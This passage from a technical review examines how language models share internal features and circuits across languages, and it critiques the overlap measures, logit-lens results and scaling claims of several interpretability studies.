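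The model without English learned from equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Its curve rose and fell like the others, with a peak at layers 5 and 6, so a model evidently does not need English to develop multilingual features in its middle layers. This agrees with the logit-lens results from LLM-jp, whose middle layers often favoured Japanese.

### Overlap figures that do not fit their definition

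Harrasse and colleagues also report how many of each language's features are shared with other languages. With 20 per cent English in the training text, French, German, Arabic and Chinese shared an average of 77 per cent of their features with English and 89 per cent with one another. At 90 per cent English, the overlap with English was 84 per cent, about the same as the overlap among the other four languages. They conclude that a larger share of English in the training text brings the other languages' features closer to those of English.

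These percentages must come from a different rule than the one the paper describes. Under that rule, a feature belongs to a language if it is active on at least 3 per cent of tokens and at least half of the passages that activate it are in that language. A feature could then belong to two languages only if exactly half of its passages were in each, so the overlap should be close to zero.

The pattern is also odd, because one would expect related languages to overlap more, as Andrylie and colleagues found. When English made up 90 per cent of the training mixture, Chinese and Arabic overlapped by 87 per cent, but French and German by only 78 per cent. Until someone recalculates these figures from the public models, they are poor evidence about the effect of English.

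### Changing the language of the answer

In the late layers, a few features were active on 50 to 100 per cent of the tokens in one language. The attribution graphs suggest that these features get language information directly from early features and from the tokens. The dominant language had fewer of these late features. Harrasse and colleagues take this as a sign that English is the default output, which fits the weak effect of English quotation-mark features in Haiku.

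To test whether these features determine the output language, the researchers set one language's late features to zero and added another's, using activations from a translated prompt. The right word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking of next tokens. To make it the top answer, they usually had to change more features or try a range of intervention strengths.

So the late features influence the language but don't completely control it. The result is weaker than the language swap in Haiku, where the new language's word became the top prediction. Anthropic also intervened earlier in the model, changing features in the first few layers that detect the language.

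### An antonym circuit that Arabic can lack

The same study includes the closest match to Anthropic's antonym example in models with known training data. It tested the prompt *The opposite of "men" is "* in all five languages and at every share of English in the training mixture. The graphs suggested two competing mechanisms, one that leads to "women" and one that copies "men" from the prompt.

The first mechanism depends on a group of features that the researchers labelled "Men&Women". In the model trained on 90 per cent English, this group was missing from the graphs of languages in which the model answered wrongly. In the model trained on 50 per cent English, it appeared in the Arabic graph. With 20 per cent English, the group appeared in the graphs of more languages and the answers improved, especially in languages with Latin script.

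Harrasse and colleagues then added the missing group's directions to the residual stream and weakened the copying group, which produced the right answer in Arabic. However, they tried strengths from 1 to 30 for the added group and from −1 to −30 for the weakened one until the intervention worked. Strongly amplifying features associated with women could make the model say "women" whether or not the prompt asks for an opposite. Using the same strengths on an unrelated prompt would show whether this happened.

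Tokenization may explain part of Arabic's difficulty. Although the tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of each language, it splits an Arabic word into 1.97 tokens on average and an English word into 1.53. The Arabic pieces match meaningful parts of words much less often than the English pieces do. In the graphs, much of the computation in the first few layers goes to putting Arabic words back together. The more a language's words were split, the weaker the links from its tokens to the features for the answer, with a correlation of −0.82.

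Further training on Arabic, Chinese or German mostly changed features in the late layers. This would make sense if the middle layers already worked for these languages and the model mainly had to get better at producing the words. But the late layers may change most in any further training, so a model trained further on English would be a useful comparison.

### Whether sharing comes from the architecture

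Harrasse and colleagues conclude from the model without English that shared representations are "an architectural property rather than a consequence of language dominance". Since no language dominated that model, it is good evidence that shared representations don't depend on language dominance. But it doesn't show that they come from the architecture, because other features of the training data could still be the cause.

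Every model in the study learned from text in several languages that describes much the same world. Similar use across languages may be enough to produce shared features in many kinds of network, so researchers would have to change the architecture while keeping the data fixed to show that the architecture is responsible. The 4-layer models did not show the pattern, but they differed from the 12-layer ones in training text and smaller design details as well as depth. Their result could mean that depth matters, and it is evidence against the idea that any network of this type will develop middle layers that are shared across languages.

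The Arabic antonym results also suggest that the training data matters. The 12-layer models had the same architecture, but the "Men&Women" group was missing from the Arabic graph when the training data was 90 per cent English and present when it was 50 per cent English. Harrasse and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the composition of the training data partly drives the shared space.

The curve of entropy by layer is also too coarse to settle the question. It can have the same shape in two models even if only one of them shares a particular concept between Arabic and other languages. The evidence supports a more modest claim, that a sufficiently deep model trained on several languages tends to develop multilingual features in its middle layers, whether or not English is one of those languages. Which concepts are available in a given language depends on how much of that language the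 model was trained on.

### The same steps in English and Chinese

Another way to test the role of the data is to compare models that have no training text in common. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same but Different*, did this with a task that has the same structure in English and Chinese. Given "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Earlier research on GPT-2 had found that attention heads solve this in three steps:

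1. Some heads detect that one name occurs twice.
2. Other heads stop the model from attending to the repeated name.
3. A third group copies the remaining name to the output.

The multilingual model BLOOM-560M used mostly the same heads for these steps in both languages. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each head made a large contribution, using 50 examples per language. The correlation of these frequencies between English and Chinese was 0.72. As a control, they compared the English task with an unrelated English task about verb tense, and the correlation was 0.48. Some heads are probably important in almost any task, so only the difference between the two correlations is evidence of a shared circuit for this task.

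The paper then compares GPT-2, the English model, with CPM, a Chinese model with the same architecture. Although the two were trained separately, both used heads with nearly the same roles. GPT-2 also had heads that work against the correct name, which CPM lacked, while CPM had heads that suppress the repeated name in a different way. CPM was less reliable, ranking the correct name first in only 57.5 per cent of cases, compared with 97.5 per cent for GPT-2.

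GPT-2 and CPM are separate networks, so they can't share any features, yet their circuits have much the same layout. A French graph and an English graph from one model could therefore also have the same layout without sharing any features. To show that a model shares a mechanism between languages, researchers have to find the same components in both graphs, as Zhang and colleagues did in BLOOM. But the task they studied mainly requires copying a name, so their result provides little evidence about shared concepts.

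Where the two languages differ, a model can use an extra component for one of them. English marks the past tense on the verb ("walk", "walked") and Chinese does not. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2-0.5B on sentences such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also walked." They found an attention head that copies the verb in both languages, and another that promotes past-tense forms and was frequently active only in English. The feed-forward layers helped produce the English ending but had no such role in Chinese.

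### Questions that a model answers in English but not in Italian

A shared circuit can also work in one language and fail in another. *Bridging the Language Gap*, a 2026 conference paper by Sun, Huang and colleagues, studied questions that require two facts. Qwen2.5-7B answered "Washington" when asked in English for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship, but "Toronto" when asked in Italian.

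The circuits were traced backwards from the answer using a gradient-based estimate of activation patching. The method also traces why a head attends to a particular token, which attribution graphs leave out. It uses single neurons instead of features, so it doesn't require training a dictionary, but most neurons are polysemantic.

Many of the important neurons were the same in different languages. One neuron in layer 21, for instance, responded to the United States in English, Chinese and Arabic. In the Anna Faris example, the same attention head led to neurons for America in the English run and neurons for Canada in the Italian run. When Sun and colleagues multiplied the activity of the America neurons by 10 and the activity of the Canada neurons by −10, the Italian answer became "Washington". They conclude that the model stores the knowledge but fails to retrieve it in some languages.

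This explanation does not fully account for the example. If the model had only picked the wrong country, it should have answered "Ottawa", the capital of Canada, so the Italian run must have gone wrong at the second step too. The researchers also chose questions that the model answered correctly in English, which guarantees that it had the knowledge in some form. On their full test set, it answered only 23 per cent of the English questions correctly, so many of its failures in other languages could still come from a lack of knowledge.

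As a further test, they trained only the heads that their analysis ranked as most important, using 2,000 Japanese examples. If misdirected attention is the problem, this training should help in other languages too.

| Parts trained | Accuracy in Japanese | Average accuracy in eight languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 15.3% |
| Whole model | 22.4% | 15.2% |
| "Bottom-100" heads | 17.1% | 17.6% |
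| Top 20 heads | 19.6% | 18.2% |
| Top 40 heads | 20.3% | 18.6% |
| Top 160 heads | 19.6% | 18.0% |

Training the top 40 heads raised average accuracy by 3.3 points, with gains in every language. But training the "Bottom-100" heads, presumably the lowest-ranked ones, raised it by 2.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training any small set of attention heads, which changes the model less than training all of it. Only the extra 1.1 points support the diagnosis of misdirected attention.

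### How a second language rearranges English concepts

If languages share concepts, learning one language might change how a model represents concepts in another. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested this with 40 models, each with 310 million parameters. Some learned only English, and the rest learned English and one other language: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. All had the same architecture, tokenizer and training procedure.

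The researchers measured where 1,000 English concepts lie along 50 contrasts, such as red and white or individualism and collectivism. A wedding dress, for instance, might lie closer to white in one model and closer to red in another. For each contrast, let u be the direction from one end to the other and x_w the vector for concept w. The disagreement between models A and B is the average difference in position:

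$$D = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{w \in C}\left|\,x_w^{A}\cdot u^{A} - x_w^{B}\cdot u^{B}\right|$$

Two models trained on the same English text still differ a little because they start from different random numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models that differ only in those numbers. A positive result means that adding a language changed the positions more than changing the starting numbers usually does.

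They couldn't match both the amount of English and the total amount of training, because adding a second language changes one or the other. They matched each in turn, with the same English documents and with different ones:

| What was equal | English documents | English steps, English-only and bilingual model | Total steps, English-only and bilingual model | Median extra disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
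| Amount of English | Same | 1,500 and 1,500 | 1,500 and 3,000 | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | Different | 1,500 and 1,500 | 1,500 and 3,000 | 0.18 |
| Total training | Same | 3,000 and 1,500 | 3,000 and 3,000 | 0.53 |
| Total training | Different | 3,000 and 1,500 | 3,000 and 3,000 | 0.32 |

The extra disagreement was positive in all 32 comparisons, one for each combination of language and row. It was already present after 500 steps and was largest, on average, in the middle layers, where other studies find the most sharing. The much larger figure in the third row suggests that having less English in the training data accounts for some of the effect there. The first row is the better guide to the effect of the second language, though its bilingual models also trained for twice as long.

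Some of the checks are weaker than they appear. Before comparing two models, Mukherjee and colleagues rotated one model's vectors to match the other's on 3,000 common English words. The average disagreement, D, was 0.386 whether they fitted the rotation to the input vectors or to the vectors inside the model, and they took this as a sign that the result is robust. But a rotation turns the concepts and the contrasts together, so it can't change D. A more flexible transformation, which can change D, gave 0.580.

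They also report that the models differ more in their internal vectors than in their input vectors. D is 0.386 for the internal vectors and 0.014 for the input vectors, but D depends on the length of the vectors as well as their direction. When the researchers compared each concept's 25 nearest neighbours instead, the extra disagreement was smaller inside the model (0.015) than at the input (0.029). The peak in the middle layers is better supported, because it remained when they gave every vector the same length.

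Shared features would explain why training on a second language changes a model's English concepts. If one feature represents a wedding dress in both English and Chinese, training on Chinese text about red wedding dresses would affect the English concept too. But English concepts could also shift without shared features if the two languages compete for the model's limited capacity. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

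The direction of the shifts could help distinguish shared meaning from competition for room as the cause. Different second languages sometimes moved the same concept towards opposite ends of a contrast, which shows that the effect depends on the language. If shared meaning is the cause, each shift should follow the associations in that language's training text, whereas competition for room gives no reason to expect this. Testing this would also require several models per language, each with a different random starting point, because the study had only one per bilingual condition. The researchers did not examine the models' output either, so the shifts may not affect the English they write.

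## Whether larger models share more across languages

Anthropic's claim that larger models share more features between languages is based on two models, three languages and one measure, and the two models differed in more than size. Studies of open models cover more sizes, but they use different measures and their results conflict.

Larger models might share either more or less across languages. A small network has little room, so it may have to reuse the same parts for several languages, while a larger one could have separate parts for each. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022), which concerns models that represent text but don't generate it, discusses this "bottleneck" argument and whether shared representations stop improving or get worse beyond some model size. But a small model may also fail to share a concept between English and Arabic simply because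 it never learned the concept in Arabic.

### What changes along with size

Larger models often learn from more text, or from a different mixture of languages, and either could change how much they share across languages. They also have more layers, so researchers have to compare layers at the same relative depth. Layer 10 is near the end of a 12-layer model but early in a 62-layer one. Skill in each language matters too, since a model that handles Serbian badly has few Serbian concepts to connect to those in other languages.

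Dictionary size can also affect the measured overlap. When Karne replaced the 16,384-feature dictionaries for Gemma 3 27B with ones of about 262,000 features, overlap fell at all depths. If a larger model comes with a wider dictionary, a comparison with smaller models may therefore understate its overlap.

The number of active features can also differ between models. *ScopeSAE* (2026) sets this number in proportion to the length of a model's vectors, so more features are active on each token in a larger model. It found 433 interpretable features in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 14,022 in Llama-3.1-8B. Scaling the number this way may be sensible for describing each model, but it makes raw overlap hard to compare between them.

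### How more active features can look like more sharing

If two unrelated texts each activate k features at random from a dictionary of N, they have about k²/N features in common by chance. Their expected overlap is roughly:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{k^2/N}{2k - k^2/N} = \frac{k}{2N - k}$$

This rises with k even though the texts have nothing to do with each other.

Suppose a small and a large model each have a dictionary of 1,000 features, with 100 active per text in the small model and 400 in the large one. In both models, 20 of the active features represent the meaning that a paragraph and its French translation share, and the other active features are random.

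| Invented model | Active per text | In common, unrelated texts | Overlap, unrelated texts | In common, translations | Overlap, translations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 10 | 0.053 | 27 | 0.156 | 0.103 |
| Large | 400 | 160 | 0.250 | 167 | 0.264 | 0.014 |

In the small model, the translations share the 20 meaningful features plus about 7 others by chance. In the large model, the number shared by chance rises to about 147. The rise in raw overlap from 0.156 to 0.264 does not show more sharing of meaningful features, because the overlap between unrelated texts rises even more.

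Subtracting the baseline removes the false increase, but the result doesn't measure how many concepts are shared. The difference falls from 0.103 to 0.014 because the same 20 features now make up a much smaller share of the active features. For a fair comparison, researchers need both a baseline and similar numbers of active features.

Qwen3 shows a milder version of this pattern. When Specht and colleagues measured clusters, the raw figure for translations was higher in the 32-billion-parameter model than in the 4-billion-parameter one, but it exceeded the baseline by less. Clusters aren't features, but this comparison is within one model family, and it doesn't support the claim that sharing grows with size.

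### Serbian in two alphabets

The most detailed evidence that larger models share more across languages comes from *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), which compared Serbian written in Latin and Cyrillic letters in five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Comparing the same text in two scripts is a cleaner test of shared features than comparing translations. Changing the script preserves word order, grammar and shades of meaning, all of which a translation can alter. The tokenizer still turns the two versions into entirely different tokens, so shared tokens can't explain the overlap in features.

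Comparing Serbian text in Latin and Cyrillic scripts is also a narrower test, because both versions are in the same language. A model could learn which letters correspond and treat the two spellings as the same words, yet share no features between Serbian and English.

Karne wrote 30 short sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, and recorded which features were active on the last token at three or four layers of each model. Each dictionary had 65,536 features. The table gives feature overlap averaged over those layers. The last two columns show how much more a sentence overlaps with its paraphrase than with an unrelated sentence when both are in the same script.

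| Model size | Same sentence, two scripts | Unrelated sentences, two scripts | Difference | Paraphrase minus unrelated, English | Paraphrase minus unrelated, Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 4 billion | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 27 billion | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

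Karne concludes that script affects larger models less. The difference in the fourth column grows at every step, from 0.08 to 0.44, but more than half of this growth comes from the falling baseline rather than from rising overlap between the two versions of a sentence.

A large part of the growth between scripts probably comes from larger models being better at Serbian in general. The last two columns show that in English, the smallest model separates paraphrases from unrelated sentences as well as the largest one does, but in Serbian it barely separates them, even when both sentences are in the same alphabet.

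Larger models' better Serbian doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. Between 4 and 27 billion parameters, the value in the Serbian paraphrase column rises by only 0.03, while the difference between scripts grows by more than 0.1. Another comparison in the same data suggests this too. Rewording a Serbian sentence lowers its overlap with the original, and changing the alphabet as well lowers it further, by 0.12 in the smallest model and 0.03 in the largest.

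The sample is small, and Karne gives the dictionaries' sparsity only as "medium", so the number of active features may have varied between models. Every sentence also exists in English, but none of the 14 comparisons pairs a Serbian sentence with its English translation. The results are good evidence that larger Gemma models depend less on the alphabet and weaker evidence that they share more between languages.

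### English and Russian at three sizes

Karne's other study, on feature labels, nearly repeats Anthropic's measurement on one open model family. Karne compared English sentences with Russian paraphrases in Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B, using the same 300 sentences. The dictionaries had the same width and similar numbers of active features, which removes two of the main distortions.

At each model size, English and Russian sentences with the same meaning overlapped far more than unrelated ones. Changing the alphabet also reduced overlap less than changing the language did, though the curves were noisier in the smallest model. Karne presents this consistency as a sign that the findings hold regardless of scale, and doesn't report that overlap grows with size. The study gives exact averages only for the largest Gemma, so a modest increase is still possible.

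The baselines were nearly identical at the three sizes, including the baseline for unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, the same kind of baseline fell from 0.32 to 0.21 between 1 and 27 billion parameters. That drop may therefore come from the choice of dictionaries or sentences rather than from the models. Much of the apparent effect of scale in that study depends on the drop.

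Larger models did not remove the disadvantage of less common languages either. At all three sizes, features whose labels describe content missed Serbian sentences more often than English or Russian ones, and the gap between Cyrillic and Latin script grew with depth.

### Differences between families

Model family can matter more than size. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared features in five models on the same problems in six languages. It used only problems that the model solved in every language, which controls for skill. With ordinary SAEs, Gemma shared 87 to 96 per cent of its features across languages at all the layers tested, while Llama shared 4 to 6 per cent. In Qwen, the figure rose from 11–15 per cent in the earliest layers tested to 50–62 per cent in the deepest.

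The paper suggests that architecture matters more than scale, since models of similar size had such different results. That is possible, but the model families also differ in training data and tokenizers. Some of the gap between Gemma and Llama probably comes from the dictionaries. With public dictionaries, Karne found an average overlap between Serbian scripts of 0.73 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.48 in Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller gap in the same direction.

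*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared the circuits that models use to make verbs agree with their subjects in different languages, and also found no simple trend with size. In some model families, the circuits became more similar across languages as the models grew, while in others similarity levelled off or changed only modestly. Models with similar accuracy could differ noticeably in how much their circuits overlapped, so better performance in a language doesn't guarantee more sharing.

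### The same reasoning in prose, code and mathematics

Concepts can also be expressed in forms other than ordinary sentences. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) expressed 18 kinds of reasoning, such as "if it rains, the ground is wet; it rains; so the ground is wet", in English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. They used three examples of each kind in each form, for a total of 324 texts.

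For each model, the distances between its vectors for every pair of texts were correlated with two patterns. In the first, texts about the same kind of reasoning are close together and all others are far apart. The second groups the texts by form instead. The table shows each model's highest correlation with each pattern. The last column measures how similarly the English, French and Chinese versions are arranged, on a scale from 0 to 1.

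| Model | Parameters | Same reasoning | Same form | Similarity between languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 0.100 | 0.430 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 0.126 | 0.501 | 0.812 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.150 | 0.485 | 0.844 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 0.200 | 0.529 | 0.867 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 0.165 | 0.525 | 0.835 |

Yuan and Su conclude that the signal for reasoning strengthens with scale, from 0.100 to 0.200, while form remains dominant. But the lower score is GPT-2 XL's and the higher is Mistral-7B's, and these models come from different families and years. The two 7-billion-parameter models differ by 0.05, twice the difference between the two sizes of Qwen. Llama, the largest of the five, scores lower than Mistral, and Yuan and Su accept that training data matters too.

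The Qwen models provide the only comparison within a family. Their signal for reasoning rose from 0.126 to 0.150, a small increase based on two models.

GPT-2 XL scores 0.751 on similarity between languages even though it was trained mostly on English, so most of that score can't come from understanding all three languages. Without a baseline of unrelated texts, it is unclear how much of the rise to 0.867 reflects shared meaning.

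Yuan and Su also extracted the ten directions that best separate the kinds of reasoning. Within these directions, the signal was 0.317 in GPT-2 XL and between 0.357 and 0.368 in the other four models, so most of the variation between models disappeared. This is partly a result of the method, because they chose the directions using the same labels. But when they left three kinds of reasoning out of the extraction and tested on those, GPT-2 XL still scored 0.39, compared with 0.42 for Mistral and 0.41 for Llama. The reasoning may take up a larger part of the newer models' activity without being represented much more clearly.

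Patching did not show a trend with size either. Yuan and Su copied the last-token vector from an English text into a run on the Chinese version and counted how many of the ten most probable next tokens stayed the same. The overlap was highest in GPT-2 XL, at 50 per cent, and lowest in Llama, at 27 per cent. A model that handles Chinese badly may make similar, generic predictions whatever vector it receives, so this measure can give a weak model a high score, and the result isn't evidence that GPT-2 XL shares the most across languages.

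### Shared neurons in newer generations

An increase in sharing over time can look like an effect of model size. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 9 billion parameters. It examined single neurons instead of dictionary features, in six languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Thai and Swahili.

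A neuron here is a row or column in one of the model's weight matrices. It counts as related to a language if removing it would noticeably change the result on the sentences in that language, and as shared if it is related to all six. The rest of a language's neurons count as exclusive. The main measure compares the two groups:

$$\text{shared neuron ratio} = \frac{\text{number of shared neurons}}{\text{average number of exclusive neurons per language}}$$

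The ratio rose from one generation to the next among models of similar size in the same family, for instance from Qwen1.5-7B to Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. It also correlated with scores on multilingual tests, at 0.92 on average within such groups. Size stays about the same in these comparisons, so it can't be the cause, and they are better evidence that training matters.

The definition of "exclusive" affects the result. A neuron related to five languages but not to Swahili counts as exclusive in each of the five. If a newer model learns Swahili better and uses the same neuron for it, the neuron counts as shared instead. Improvement in the weakest language can therefore raise the ratio a lot, even if the other five already shared everything.

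Chen and colleagues also tested how much the neurons matter, by comparing the damage per neuron from disabling each group:

$$\text{importance} = \frac{\text{rise in perplexity per shared neuron disabled}}{\text{rise in perplexity per exclusive neuron disabled}}$$

In Llama 1 and the Qwen1.5 models, the two groups were about equally important. In Qwen2.5, disabling the shared neurons often did orders of magnitude more damage than disabling the other group. Disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect. This is stronger evidence than the count, because it shows that newer models rely on the shared neurons. However, a neuron needed in all six languages need not represent a concept, since it could handle something as basic as keeping activations in a normal range.

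Chen and colleagues classify the importance scores of shared neurons as low in Llama-3.2-1B, medium in Llama-3.2-3B and high in Llama-3.1-8B. This fits the claim that sharing grows with scale, although the 8-billion-parameter model comes from a separate release. Chen and colleagues did not test models above 9 billion parameters.

### Larger models that move away from English

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, reach the opposite conclusion. They studied Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion, using multiple-choice tests in up to 122 languages. With the logit lens, they compared how probable the answer options were in the language of the question and in English:

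$$r = \log \frac{p(\text{options in the question's language})}{p(\text{options in English})}$$

A negative r means the layer favours English. In the two smaller Gemma models and Qwen 3B, r was negative in the middle layers and rose again near the output, much as in Llama 2. In Gemma 27B, the language of the question overtook English from layer 22 onwards, and the two larger Qwen models showed a similar trend.

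Lim and colleagues interpret this as larger models leaving a shared space and working in a separate space for each language. They attribute the change to capacity, since a larger model can store and retrieve knowledge in each language independently. But they define the shared space by its closeness to English, and a model could still be using shared concepts when the lens produces words in another language. In BLOOM's middle layers, for example, translations had similar vectors, but the lens showed no clear leading language.

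Size alone doesn't explain the results well either. Qwen 7B behaves like a large model in this study and Gemma 9B like a small one. The mixture of training data could account for this, since Qwen's developers trained it to follow instructions in several languages. Llama 2 is another exception, because Wendler and colleagues found the same move through English at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. If more capacity were enough to make a model favour the language of the prompt, the largest Llama 2 should have differed from the smallest. However, the tasks were different, since Llama 2 translated or repeated single words.

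Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the lens. Lim and colleagues compressed the vectors for 50 translated questions to two dimensions and plotted them. In Gemma 9B, most languages lay close together between layers 18 and 38. In Gemma 27B, they only partly overlapped, between layers 14 and 26, and then formed tighter groups by language. The models do differ, but such a plot shows only the directions in which the vectors vary most. If the larger model marks the language of the text more strongly, the plot will separate the languages even if the rest of each vector still holds the same meaning across languages.

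In Qwen, the link between a language's r and the transfer it received from other languages weakened with model size on one test but stayed strong on another. On a reading test, languages with a higher r received less transfer in the smallest model, with a correlation of −0.5, but the correlation was −0.1 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.0 in the largest. On a test of common sense in ten languages, the correlation was about −0.9 or stronger at all three sizes.

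Their measure of transfer also needs a baseline. It is the share of questions answered correctly in one language that the model also answers correctly in another:

$$\text{transfer}(A \to B) = \frac{\text{questions correct in both A and B}}{\text{questions correct in A}}$$

If a model's answers in languages A and B were unrelated, transfer from A to B would equal the model's accuracy in B. On the reading test, Qwen 3B had an average accuracy of 52 per cent and an average transfer of 60 per cent, only 8 points more than unrelated answers would produce. Some of those 8 points could arise because some questions are easier in every language. As larger models become more accurate, transfer rises whether or not they share more knowledge across languages.

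Lim and colleagues then steered the models by adding the average difference between vectors for English questions and for the same questions in another language. This made the smaller models more accurate and brought their answers closer to those they gave in English. Steering worked less well in larger models, and in Qwen 32B, greater agreement with English sometimes came with lower accuracy. A larger model that already does well in a language may have little to gain from being steered towards English, so the weaker effect doesn't show that it represents languages separately.

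### How a model can share more and look less English

These studies can disagree because a model can strengthen its shared concepts and its language-specific signals at the same time. The invented example for the logit lens shows how. Its stored vectors were c + e for "flower" and 0.7c + z for "花", where c represents the concept and e and z represent what is specific to each word. Let all three have length 1 and be at right angles to each other.

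Suppose a small model's middle layers contain only the concept, while a large model represents the concept more strongly and adds the language of the text:

| Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Vector on Chinese text | 10c | 12c + 6z |
| Vector on English text | 10c | 12c + 6e |
| Lens scores on Chinese text, "flower" and "花" | 10 and 7 | 12 and 14.4 |
| Language shown by the lens on Chinese text | English | Chinese |
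| Cosine between the two vectors | 1 | 0.8 |
| Size of the shared part | 10 | 12 |

The lens and the cosine both suggest that the large model shares less across languages, although its shared part is bigger. Feature overlap would barely change. If the two languages share 40 concept features and each adds two features of its own, overlap falls only from 1 to 40/44, or 0.91. It could easily rise if the languages also shared more concept features in the large model.

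On this account, the findings for Gemma 3 and Gemma 2 are compatible. In a larger model, the features active on a Serbian sentence can depend less on its alphabet while the middle layers move closer to the words of the language the model is reading. The studies tested different generations of Gemma on different languages, so they don't show that both happen in the same model.

An intervention would separate the two parts better than any of these measures, because overlap alone doesn't show what the features do. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* found this for translation. Researchers could take models from one family, replace a concept in a Chinese prompt with one from an English prompt, and check how often the Chinese answer changes correctly at each model size. They would have to limit the test to concepts that every model already handles correctly in both languages.
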